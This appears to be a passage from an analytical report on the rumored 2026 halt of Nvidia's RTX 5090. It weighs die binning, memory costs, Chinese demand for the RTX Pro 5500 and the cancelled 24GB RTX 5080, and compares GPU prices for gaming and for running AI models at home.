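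The professional cards cost more to build, so the difference in price overstates the difference in profit. TechRadar argued that the extra 52GB of memory in an RTX Pro 5500 explains only a small part of the price gap, but gave no figure for the memory's cost. A shop price gives a rough upper limit. In late November Best Buy was selling an RTX 5070 Ti with 16GB of GDDR7 for $1,199, or $75 per gigabyte for the whole card, including the GPU and cooler. The memory alone must cost less than that, unless someone was selling at a loss or using up memory bought earlier. At $75 per gigabyte, 52GB would cost $3,900, while the gap between the RTX Pro 5500's Chinese price and the RTX 5090's list price is about $9,400. TechRadar is therefore very likely right, although the larger memory chips in the professional card may cost more per gigabyte.

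### Why a reseller's $8,000 does not reach Nvidia

In the last row of the table, an RTX 5090 at Newegg's November price sells for more per gigabyte of memory than an RTX Pro 6000. This complicates the argument, because if Nvidia received that full price and memory were its only constraint, it would earn more by making gaming cards.

Nvidia does not collect most of the increase in a card's price. Suppose a card maker buys a kit from Nvidia in June and sells the finished card to a shop, which sells it to a reseller for $5,000 at the end of August. In October the reseller sells it for $8,000. The reseller keeps the extra $3,000, and Nvidia receives only what the card maker paid in June.

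Nvidia can claim some of the increase by charging more for the next kits. It does not publish kit prices, but it has probably raised them already because memory is so expensive. The comparison with the $1,999 list price, which TechRadar and others made, therefore overstates the advantage of the professional cards. On 1 September, before the resellers took over, the cheapest RTX 5090 in the US cost $4,999, or $156 per gigabyte, more than the $136 per gigabyte that the Chinese companies would pay for an RTX Pro 5500. If Nvidia received a similar share of both prices, moving scarce memory to the professional card would have lost it money.

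The comparison per die is more robust. Even compared with Newegg's price of $6,599, the Chinese price for an RTX Pro 5500 is 1.7 times as high, and that for an RTX Pro 6000 is 2.4 times as high. So if dies are scarce, Nvidia has a clear reason to favor professional cards. If memory is scarce, whether it has that reason depends on kit prices that only Nvidia and its customers know.

### Sorting the dies

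Nvidia can't put every GB202 into its most expensive card. After testing the dies, it sorts them by how many of their 192 blocks of cores (SMs) work well enough, a process called binning. TechRadar, drawing on a comparison by Tom's Hardware, gives the number that each card needs:

| Card | Working SMs needed | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 6000 | 188 | 96GB |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | 32GB |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 170 | 84GB |
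| RTX Pro 6000D (China only) | 156 | 84GB |
| RTX Pro 5000 | 110 | 48GB or 72GB |

Until September 2026, Nvidia had a good technical reason to keep making the RTX 5090, because the card made much better use of dies that were not good enough for an RTX Pro 6000. A die with 175 working SMs, for example, had too few for that card. Nvidia could use it in an RTX Pro 6000D, which it sells only in China, but would have had to switch off 19 working SMs. For an RTX Pro 5000, it would have had to switch off 65.

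The RTX Pro 5500 removed most of that reason. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* reported on 14 September that the card has the same 170 active SMs as the RTX 5090. TechRadar also found the same 96MB of L2 cache, so a die with some faulty cache can go into either card. The professional card needs fewer working memory connections, because its 28 memory chips are arranged in 14 pairs across the two sides of the board, while the RTX 5090's wider bus connects to 16 single chips. A die with a fault in one of its memory connections could therefore be unusable in an RTX 5090 but still work in an RTX Pro 5500.

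Nvidia does not publish how many dies fall into each group, but a rough estimate suggests that some RTX 5090s used dies good enough for the RTX Pro 6000. If the process leaves one random defect in every 10 square centimeters of silicon, a plausible rate for mature production, a 7.5-square-centimeter GB202 die has 0.75 defects on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for random events, 47% of dies then have no defect and 96% have two or fewer. If each defect disabled two SMs, a die with two defects would still have the 188 that an RTX Pro 6000 needs.

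Real dies are worse than that, because some defects affect circuits that the whole chip shares, and some SMs work but run too slowly or use too much power. Even so, Nvidia probably switches off many working SMs to make RTX 5090s, and could have sold some of those dies as RTX Pro 6000s with enough buyers and memory. Without the RTX 5090, Nvidia would waste few usable GB202 dies.

The report on the RTX Pro 5500 appeared on the same day as the report that the RTX 5090 had vanished from American online shops. Nvidia must have set some dies aside before the professional card went on sale, and this may have contributed to the RTX 5090 shortage. The dates are equally consistent with a shortage of memory.

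### What a halt would free for data centers

A halt would directly help only data centers that use RTX Pro cards. Nvidia's largest AI systems need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, neither of which GB202 uses. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the GPU, and advanced packaging joins the GPU dies and the memory stacks on a common base.

| Input | What one fewer RTX 5090 frees | What Nvidia could use it for |
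|---|---|---|
| Finished GB202 die | One | An RTX Pro card |
| GDDR7 memory | 32GB | Other GeForce cards, and professional cards that take the same chips |
| TSMC wafers | About a seventieth of a wafer, if Nvidia orders fewer GB202s | Other chips on a similar process, some months later |
| HBM | None | – |
| Advanced packaging | None | – |

The wafers are the only item in the table that Nvidia could use to make more of its large AI GPUs. A data-center Blackwell GPU has more than twice as many transistors as a GB202, so Nvidia would have to give up at least two gaming dies for each one. It would also need HBM and packaging, and if either is the bottleneck, extra wafers would not produce more GPUs. The wafers also would not directly help Nvidia make its newer Rubin GPUs, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometer process.

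The RTX 5090 uses 2GB GDDR7 memory chips, while the RTX Pro 5500 uses 3GB ones, according to TechRadar. Canceling the gaming card therefore wouldn't directly supply memory for the professional one. Memory makers could produce more 3GB chips and fewer 2GB ones, but that takes time.

The 2GB memory chips from one RTX 5090 would be enough for two 16GB RTX 5080s. The RTX 5080 had a list price of $999 at launch, so two would have sold for $1,998, almost exactly the price of one RTX 5090. Their two smaller dies also use about as much silicon as the RTX 5090's single GB202. At those prices Nvidia had little to gain from giving up the RTX 5090 to make more RTX 5080s, its next-best gaming card, so the financial case for a halt depends on professional cards.

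### The Chinese orders for the RTX Pro 5500

AI users pay so much for these cards largely because of the memory. To run quickly, an AI model has to fit in the memory of one GPU or be divided among several. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70GB, so it fits on one RTX Pro 5500 but would need at least three RTX 5090s. TechRadar notes that users can also split the professional card into two isolated 42GB halves, so two jobs can share it.

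The largest known demand comes from China. According to the Reuters story, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, and total Chinese orders exceed six million. The card is a workstation model, but it is among the most powerful Nvidia products these companies can still buy. American export rules bar the data-center B300 and require a license for the older H200.

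Nvidia has told customers it can't guarantee these orders. One of Reuters' sources said buyers might get 5 to 10% of what they had asked for, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards. Another said Nvidia could make no more than three million worldwide in 2027. Both estimates can be right if Nvidia expects to produce far fewer than three million or to keep most of them for customers elsewhere. Companies that expect to get a tenth of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need, so six million probably overstates real demand.

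Three million cards would need 252 million gigabytes of GDDR7, enough for almost 16 million RTX 5080s. Card makers ship about 11 million cards with Nvidia chips in a quarter, and many of those have less memory than an RTX 5080. Nvidia could hardly free up that much memory by stopping the RTX 5090 alone. It would also have to take memory from cheaper GeForce cards or get considerably more from its suppliers.

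Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) later pointed to a much slower start. It reported on 5 November that Chinese buyers expected only tens of thousands of RTX Pro 5500s by early 2027, about 1% of their orders over four months. That would be around 60,000 cards, and fewer than 1,000 wafers could supply the GB202 dies for them, even if some dies were faulty. The figure comes from a secondary source and may be wrong. If it is right, either Nvidia is sending most of its 170-SM dies elsewhere or a shortage of something else, probably memory, is limiting production of the card. If dies are not the limit, taking them from gamers would do little to fill the Chinese orders.

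### AI users who buy the gaming card

Some AI companies have been buying RTX 5090s themselves. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* (2025) covered an analysts' report, posted on X by the leaker @Jukan, about Nvidia's plans for the B40, an AI chip for China. After visiting companies in Asia, the analysts concluded that Chinese firms were still "largely dependent" on RTX 5090s and older Hopper data-center chips, along with some local ones, to run their AI models. They expected Nvidia to make 900,000 B40s in the second half of 2025, down from a planned 1.5 to 2 million.

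The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Tom's Hardware wrote that many people already use the RTX 5090 for AI, but didn't say how many. TechRadar covered a story that AI server builders were buying the card by the pallet, but warned that the photos supporting it might be AI-generated.

This demand gives Nvidia a second possible motive for ending the RTX 5090, which is to stop companies from buying it instead of the RTX Pro 6000. At list price, three RTX 5090s provide 96GB of memory for $5,997, while one RTX Pro 6000 with the same amount costs $16,000. A company that can divide its work among several cards therefore has a good reason to buy the gaming version, and Nvidia loses a more profitable sale when it does.

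Three RTX 5090s at Newegg's November price cost $19,797, more than an RTX Pro 6000 at its last reported price. So an AI company that needs a lot of memory already has little reason to choose the gaming card unless it can't get the professional one. Nvidia would therefore gain less by withdrawing the RTX 5090 now than it would have in 2025.

### A small part of Nvidia's revenue

Gaming matters much less to Nvidia's finances than it once did. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centers. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) put revenue from the rest of the company at about $8.2 billion, or 7% of the total.

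secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, divides the total further:

| Business | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center: Hyperscale (the largest cloud companies) | $60.1 billion | 52% |
| Data Center: AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | $47.5 billion | 41% |
| Edge Computing | $8.2 billion | 7% |

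Gaming is only part of Edge Computing, so it accounts for less than 7% of Nvidia's revenue, and the RTX 5090 accounts for even less. If Nvidia sold a million RTX 5090s in a quarter and received the full list price, it would take in $2 billion, or 1.7% of revenue. If it sold the same million chips in RTX Pro 5500s at the Chinese price, it would take in $11.4 billion.

Sales on that scale should be visible in Nvidia's accounts. Three million RTX Pro 5500s a year would bring in about $8.6 billion a quarter. If Nvidia counts them as workstation sales, they would more than double the revenue of its Edge Computing division. That revenue grew by 42% over the year, but Nvidia does not report how much of that came from professional cards.

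Nvidia earns far less from all its GB202 products than from its newest AI systems. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell data-center line, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Nvidia therefore has a strong reason to move wafers, staff and suppliers to those systems where it can.

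Lilly compared the reported halt to Micron's decision to close Crucial, the brand under which the American memory maker sold memory and storage to consumers. Micron's Sumit Sadana said the closure was meant to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". Lilly noted that Micron's share price had soared since. The example shows that a chip company may drop a well-known consumer business to serve data-center customers, and that investors may not object.

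But Micron announced its decision and gave the reason, whereas Nvidia denies having discontinued the RTX 5090. Micron also left a whole consumer business, while Nvidia would be dropping one model from a range that sells in the millions, which is easier to do without an announcement.

### Reasons to keep making the RTX 5090

Continuing to make the RTX 5090 would cost Nvidia very little. If it set aside 100,000 dies a year for the card that it could otherwise sell in RTX Pro 5500s, it would give up about $940 million, or roughly 0.2% of a year's revenue at the current rate. This estimate uses the RTX 5090's list price and the Chinese price for the professional card. The real loss would be smaller because each RTX 5090 needs less memory and Nvidia can charge more for the kits.

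In return, Nvidia would keep its fastest gaming card, which draws attention to the cheaper models, and keep programmers and students working on its hardware. Fisher made a similar argument when he defended GeForce in Taipei. He had an obvious interest in saying so at a consumer launch, but the history supports him. If Nvidia stopped now, gamers could wait a long time for a successor. HWCooling, citing MEGAsizeGPU, expected the next generation in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

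Relying on Chinese orders would be risky too. In 2025 an American export rule apparently ended the RTX 5090D within weeks, and the US government could restrict the RTX Pro 5500 in the same way. Nvidia would then have a large supply of 170-SM dies and need to find other customers quickly. Card makers that still had RTX 5090 designs in production could take some of the dies.

Nvidia would keep most of these benefits if it made only a small number of RTX 5090s and sold them at a high price, and nearly all the dies would still be available for professional cards. The economics therefore make a low rate of production about as plausible as a halt.

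### Why the motive is not proof

TechRadar concluded that Nvidia has little commercial reason to use a 170-SM die in anything but the RTX Pro 5500, and that this explains the worldwide RTX 5090 shortage. The conclusion depends on order figures from anonymous sources, and it holds only if dies, rather than memory, are in short supply. TechRadar also takes Nvidia's motive for diverting the dies as evidence that it did so.

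Nvidia has had a reason to favor professional cards since March 2025, when the RTX Pro 6000 launched at more than four times the RTX 5090's price, yet it kept selling the RTX 5090 for well over a year. It has more reason to favor them now because they cost more and the RTX Pro 5500 can use the same dies. That makes the leaks more believable than they would have been in 2025, although someone could also have invented a rumor based on the price gap.

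Nvidia had a similar motive to drop the RTX 5070 Ti in favor of the RTX 5080, but it only cut the supply of the 5070 Ti for a time. A motive alone therefore doesn't prove that Nvidia stopped making a card.

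## The rumored 24GB RTX 5080 as the top gaming card

If Nvidia has stopped supplying the RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card left in its range is the RTX 5080, which has half as many cores and 16GB of memory. According to the factory message of 10 October, a new 24GB version would replace the 16GB one and become the top model. By mid-November the rumor had changed, and according to the latest reports, Nvidia is dropping the 24GB card because its memory costs too much and keeping the 16GB one.

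### A launch and a cancellation, both unconfirmed

Nvidia never announced a 24GB RTX 5080, so both its launch and its cancellation are rumors. The leaker @hongxing2020 published the first claim, and Silva repeated it but warned that most of the rumored updates to this generation of cards had not happened.

A more specific rumor followed at the end of October, when *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 24GB May Replace 16GB Card Right After Christmas* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Nvidia was bringing the card forward to this winter while stocks of the 16GB model ran down. The source, a post at an affiliate of the Chinese trade forum Board Channels, suggested a launch in January 2027, the month of the CES trade show. Three days later, a report that card makers still had no design materials made January look unlikely.

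On 11 November, *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Nvidia had scrapped the card. TechRadar's *'They don't want to sell you powerful cards, it's that simple'* traced the news through VideoCardz to a post on the Board Channels forum. According to the post, Nvidia had told card makers in China that the January launch was off and had given no clear new date. A week later, *Tout ça pour ça ! NVIDIA annulerait la GeForce RTX 5080 24 Go* (Nerces, 2026), still using the French conditional for unconfirmed news, said that Nvidia was keeping the 16GB model because it was cheaper to make.

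The January date and its withdrawal both seem to come from the same forum and its affiliate, so the second report is not an independent check on the first. But Board Channels has been fairly reliable on launches in China. It is less clear that the card is cancelled, as TechRadar inferred from the missing date, because Nvidia could also be waiting for memory to get cheaper.

Two of the factory message's three claims were about the RTX 5080, and both now look wrong, though they may have been accurate in October. Lilly described Nvidia as "reactivating" the 16GB card, which implies Nvidia had started to wind it down. Scarce stock in late October fits this account, but an ordinary shortage would also explain it. If Nvidia did plan a 24GB card, it changed the plan within about a month, and it could change a decision about the RTX 5090 just as quickly.

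### How eight chips make 24GB

Each GDDR7 memory chip connects to the GPU through 32 data lines. The RTX 5080 has a 256-bit bus, so it has room for eight chips (256 ÷ 32). Eight 2GB chips provide 16GB, and eight 3GB chips provide 24GB.

The larger memory chip uses the same 32 data lines, so Nvidia doesn't need a new GPU or a wider bus. Its laptop RTX 5090 already pairs the RTX 5080's GB203 die with 24GB of memory. Card makers would still need new firmware and would have to test their boards with the new memory chips.

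Nvidia could not easily make the new card much faster, because the RTX 5080 already uses all 84 blocks of cores on the GB203 die. A gaming card with more cores would need GB202, the die that the leakers said Nvidia was reserving for professional cards.

Nvidia could also add memory by putting a second chip on each set of 32 lines, on the back of the board, as it does on the RTX Pro 5500. An RTX 5080 built that way would have sixteen 2GB chips, or 32GB, but card makers would need a new circuit board, and the card would compete with Nvidia's professional models.

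### What the 3GB chips cost

Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super GPUs reportedly on hold*, citing VideoCardz, put the price of a 3GB chip at $60 to $70 and a 2GB chip at about $20. At those prices, the 3GB chip costs at least three times as much for 50% more memory.

At those prices, the eight chips on a 16GB RTX 5080 cost about $160. (Club386 gives $120, apparently a multiplication error.) Eight 3GB chips cost $480 to $560, so the 24GB card would cost $320 to $400 more to build, with the same GPU. Sixteen 2GB chips would provide 32GB for $320. A 3GB chip is very unlikely to cost three times as much to manufacture as a 2GB one, so the price mostly reflects how scarce the larger chips are.

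Professional cards are one reason for the scarcity. Tom's Hardware raised the idea that Nvidia might save its 3GB chips for the RTX Pro 6000 as early as November 2025, in an article on a rumor that the shortage had killed the Super series. An RTX Pro 6000 needs 32 of the chips and an RTX Pro 5500 needs 28, while a 24GB RTX 5080 would need eight. At its August price of $16,000, the RTX Pro 6000 brings in $500 per 3GB chip. The RTX Pro 5500 brings in about $407 at the price reported for Chinese customers. A 24GB RTX 5080 would bring in $275 if it sold for $2,200, and Nvidia would receive only part of that. The professional cards also use a bigger and more expensive die, so profit per chip differs by less than these figures do.

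The plans described in the two October leaks would therefore compete for 3GB memory chips. If Nvidia moves GB202 dies from the RTX 5090 to the RTX Pro 5500, it needs more of these chips for professional cards and has fewer left for a new gaming card. The 2GB chips from the RTX 5090 would not help. The reported cancellation of the 24GB card thus fits the claim that GB202 is going to professional cards slightly better than a launch would have. This is weak support, though, because the price of the memory is reason enough to cancel the card whatever Nvidia does with GB202.

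### The RTX 5080 Super under a plainer name

The 24GB RTX 5080 is probably the card that leakers had been calling the RTX 5080 Super. In June, *GeForce RTX 50 SUPER angeblich zur CES 2027* (Schräer, 2026) listed a Super version with 24GB of memory in 3GB chips, part of a series with about 50% more memory than the existing cards. The 24GB RTX 5080 and the Super were both rumored to launch around CES 2027, and TechRadar treats them as one product.

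HotHardware's *Did NVIDIA Cancel Its GeForce RTX 50 Super Refresh?* gives the Super slightly faster memory than the RTX 5080 and a power limit of 415 watts, up from 360. The October message mentioned neither difference, so the rumored card could have been the existing RTX 5080 with higher-capacity memory chips and no other change.

If it is the same card, leakers have now reported its cancellation more than once. According to the November 2025 rumor, Nvidia was canceling the whole Super series because of the same 3GB chips, but the series was back in the news by June 2026. That is a reason to treat the latest cancellation report with some caution. Club386 thought a complete cancellation unlikely because, according to VideoCardz, at least one card maker had already received GPUs for the Super series. That evidence is weaker for the RTX 5080 Super than it would be for a new design, since its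 GPU would have the same number of cores as the one card makers already use.

### Half of an RTX 5090

Even with the extra memory, the RTX 5080 is a much smaller card than the RTX 5090. The Super column combines the rumored specifications from HotHardware with the price range Tom's Guide expected before memory became so expensive.

| | RTX 5080 | RTX 5080 Super (rumored) | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
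| Cores | 10,752 | 10,752 | 21,760 |
| Memory | 16GB | 24GB | 32GB |
| Memory bus | 256-bit | 256-bit | 512-bit |
| Bandwidth | 960GB/s | 1,024GB/s | 1,792GB/s |
| Power | 360W | 415W | 575W |
| Launch price | $999 | $999 to $1,199 | $1,999 |

The RTX 5090 has twice the cores of the RTX 5080 and 1.9 times the memory bandwidth, but reviewers at launch generally found it only around 50% faster in games at 4K. Frame rates also depend on the PC's processor and on parts of the GPU that Nvidia did not double.

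An extra 8GB would close very little of that gap. When a game fits in 16GB, the additional memory goes unused and the frame rate stays the same. The Super's 7% higher memory bandwidth would raise frame rates by a few percent at best in most games.

The exception is a game that needs more than 16GB. The GPU then has to fetch some data from the PC's main memory over a much slower connection, and the game stutters or loads blurry textures. The Tom's Guide reviewer ran into memory limits when testing the 12GB RTX 5070 and the 8GB RTX 5060. Such limits are rarer with 16GB, and mostly affect games played at 4K with the highest texture settings, ray tracing and frame generation all on, or games with large fan-made texture packs. In those cases, a 24GB card could run the game far more smoothly than a 16GB card with the same GPU. So for most players, the 24GB RTX 5080 would have been useful mainly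 if future games needed more memory, and it would have been a poor substitute for an RTX 5090.

### A 30-billion-parameter model at home

The extra memory matters more to people who run AI models on their own PCs. They usually compress a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) by storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits. The parameters then take up 30GB at 8 bits or 15GB at 4 bits.

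The model also needs working memory, mainly to keep track of the conversation so far. The amount depends on the model and grows with the length of the text, but 3 billion bytes is a reasonable allowance for a fairly short session. That brings the total to 33 billion bytes at 8 bits and 18 billion at 4 bits.

Graphics memory is sold in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than a billion bytes, and at these sizes the difference matters.

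| Card memory | Capacity in billions of bytes | At 4 bits (18 billion bytes) | At 8 bits (33 billion bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16GB | 17.2 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 24GB | 25.8 | Fits, with room for longer texts | Does not fit |
| 32GB | 34.4 | Fits easily | Barely fits, if at all |

Real files are bigger than this because most compressed formats also store scaling factors, which can add half a bit per parameter, or about 2 billion bytes here. That makes the 8-bit version too big for an RTX 5090's memory, while the 4-bit version still fits comfortably in 24GB.

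So for a model of this size, 24GB would have given a home user most of what the RTX 5090 offers. A 16GB card can still run the 4-bit version if the software keeps part of it in the PC's main memory. But main memory in a typical desktop has about a tenth of the card's bandwidth, so even a small overflow slows the model noticeably.

The RTX 5090 would still be faster. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a GPU normally has to read every parameter once. At 960GB/s, an RTX 5080 with enough memory for a model with 15GB of parameters could produce at most 64 tokens a second. The RTX 5090's limit is about 119. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and run much faster on either card, but they need as much memory as other models of the same size.

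### What a 24GB version would have cost

The 16GB card has roughly doubled in price. Early in 2026, the cheapest RTX 5080 reported in TweakTown's *Higher-end GPU pain is very real* was $1,260, against a list price of $999. Later in the year, Tom's Hardware found a premium model, the Asus ROG Astral, at $2,099.99 at Best Buy, when some ordinary models were still much cheaper. By 29 October, the RTX 5080 cost more than the RTX 5090 had at launch (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*).

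The price has since come down a bit. On 29 November, Kampman (2026), in *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*, found an RTX 5080 for $1,799, hundreds of dollars below the next-cheapest offers. That was a Cyber Monday deal on one model, so the usual price was probably still around $2,000.

With the $320 to $400 of extra memory, the 24GB version would cost roughly $2,100 to $2,200 based on the November deal, or $2,300 to $2,400 based on the October price. Both ranges optimistically assume that nobody between the memory maker and the shop adds a margin on the more expensive chips. They also rely on Club386's chip prices, which may have changed.

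Nvidia could have listed the card at $1,199, the top of the range in Tom's Guide, but it would then have had to absorb much of the memory's cost, and resellers would probably have bought the cards and resold them for more. A realistic price would have been higher than the RTX 5090's original price, for a card with half as many cores. Nvidia might reasonably prefer to keep selling the 16GB model, which needs cheaper memory and sells for about $2,000 anyway.

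### What buyers can get instead

| Card | Memory | Price | Date | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32GB | $6,599 | 15 Nov | $206 |
| RTX 5080 | 16GB | $1,799 | 29 Nov | $112 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16GB | $1,199 | 23 Nov | $75 |
| RTX 5070 | 12GB | $839 | 27 Nov | $70 |

The first and third prices are the Newegg and Best Buy offers from November. The last is from *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday* (Kampman, 2026). Several were holiday deals, which can disappear within days.

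For games, the RTX 5070 Ti looks like the best value of the four. It has the same 16GB as the RTX 5080 and 83% of its cores, for two-thirds of the price. The RTX 5070 costs less, but its 12GB is already a limit in some games.

AMD's top current gaming card, the Radeon RX 9070 XT, also has 16GB of memory. TweakTown's *NVIDIA has reportedly ended GeForce RTX 5070 Ti production* called it a direct competitor of the RTX 5070 Ti, so it is an alternative to that card and not to the RTX 5090. The Next Web reported that Asus had raised the RX 9070 XT's price by $170 in a round of increases that added $207 to $222 to the RTX 5080.

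None of these cheaper cards has enough memory on its own for an AI model that needs 24GB. Two RTX 5070 Tis would have 32GB between them and cost $2,398, about as much as the canceled card might have cost. That works only if the software can split the model and the PC has the space and power for both cards. The other option is an older 24GB card, such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 or RTX 4090 or AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, but these are mostly sold second-hand, often without a warranty.
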